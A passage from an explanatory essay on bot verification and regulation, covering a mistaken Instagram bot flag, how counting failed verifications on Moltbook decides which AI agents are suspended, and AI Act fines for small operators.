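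Appeals are especially important when an automated system makes people prove they aren't bots. PPC Land describes a Reddit user who had lost her Instagram account after the site mistook her for a bot. She submitted videos of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to. Other users worried that opponents could report people with unpopular views as bots and force them through verification. Reddit's plan to treat informal accusations in comments as a signal makes this easier, although an accusation alone wouldn't have to trigger a check.

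The way a site counts failed verifications can determine which agents it suspends. After 25 February, 5.6% of Moltbook's posts failed verification. If the site suspends accounts after ten failures in total, an agent with that failure rate would be suspended after about 180 attempts on average. Wilson and colleagues' checklist asked for three comments every 20 minutes, so an agent following it could make that many attempts in about two days, even with a limit of 100 comments a day. If the site suspends only accounts that fail ten times in a row, the same agent would almost never be suspended. Operators who can afford only weaker models would probably see their agents fail more puzzles and be suspended most often under the total count.

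Legal duties can also be harder for small operators to meet than for large companies with lawyers. Fines under the AI Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The maximum for small companies is the lower of the two, but they still have to work out whether they are providers or deployers and which exceptions apply. Disclosing a commercial interest is much simpler, because an honest seller can do it in one sentence, and someone who runs an agent out of curiosity and sells nothing has no interest to disclose.
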